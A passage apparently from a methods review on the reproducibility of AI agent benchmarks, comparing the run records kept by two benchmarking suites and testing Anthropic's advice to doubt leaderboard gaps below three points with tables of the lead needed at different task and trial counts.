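Anyone repeating a comparison needs the details of everything the evaluator fixed. Two systems for running benchmarks differ widely in what they record. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attaches a manifest, a file that identifies the task and its environment, to every run on web and programming tasks. *UIBenchKit* (Le, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models and five methods at turning screenshots into web pages.

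| Needed to repeat a run | Zhong and colleagues | UIBenchKit |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest | Image digest or environment snapshot | Not listed |
| Lockfile | Not listed separately | Not listed |
| Browser and renderer version | Browser and session configuration | Playwright, no version listed |
| Limits | Budget and operating setting | Not listed |
| Harness | Version of the program that chooses actions, plus hashes of its prompts | Generation method and run configuration |
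| Verifier version | Recorded | Not listed |
| Number of trials | A seed for each run, but no count | Not listed |
| The model's output | Hashes of the raw output | Generated HTML and screenshots |

The manifest is much better for rebuilding the environment, but it lists no lockfile for packages that a model installs. Neither system lists memory and processor limits by name, although these limits can change a score by several points.

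UIBenchKit keeps the HTML, so an evaluator can regrade the same pages after correcting the renderer or the scoring. Hashes of the output don't allow this. The saved pages may still render differently later if they load a library from the internet, and UIBenchKit's basic prompt asks for pages that use one, Tailwind CSS.

Zhong and colleagues also exclude runs from their evidence if the record is incomplete or the run only tested the software. They kept 930 records and excluded 1,184. In a separate study, they compared controllers, programs that decide an agent's next action, under normal conditions and under added stress. The order reversed in all 12 comparisons they could make directly. Without a record of the conditions, the two sets of results would seem to contradict each other.

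Others have proposed similar lists. *Position* (2026), which argues for changing how coding benchmarks work, proposes that leaderboards require the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. The "Harness Card" by Zhang and colleagues also covers details such as retry rules and how the harness shortens long conversations. For models that run on a company's servers, the list should also include the date and the provider, since the service can change.

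A report should also include the result of every trial on every task. From two averages alone, a reader can't tell whether the models disagreed on 5% of the tasks or on 25%, so they can't calculate the standard error as in the example above. Wang suggests that others could measure the noise themselves with the individual results. Publishing these results takes almost no extra work because the evaluator already has them.

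### Anthropic's three-point advice

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below three percentage points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. In its experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, moderate differences in memory changed the score by just under two points. Sampling error adds another one to two points, by Anthropic's estimate.

The sampling error is probably larger on a benchmark with only 89 tasks. The next table again assumes 10% disagreement between the models and 7% between reruns. The third column gives the smallest lead that exceeds chance at the usual 95% level. The last column adds two points in case the setups differ as much as the moderate ones in Anthropic's test.

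| Tasks | Trials per task | Lead needed, matched setups | Lead needed, unmatched setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 6.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 89 | 5 | 4.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

With unmatched setups, three points is too low a threshold in every row. It would be much too low if the harnesses also differed, since OpenCode alone lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by eight to nine points. With matched setups, three points is about right for 500 tasks with one trial each, too low for a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench, and stricter than necessary for 2,000 tasks. The advice is a sensible warning about small gaps, and repairing Terminal-Bench's tasks also changed the ranking most where gaps were small. But a two-point gap on 89 tasks is not convincing even when the setups match.

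A gap below three points can also be too large to explain by chance. Claude Opus 5 failed about four of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro, and GPT-6 Astra failed about 20, a gap of 2.5 points. If each score comes from one trial per task, a gap that size would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time, even if the two models never failed the same task. Part of Opus's lead may still come from how the repair team searched for faulty tasks.
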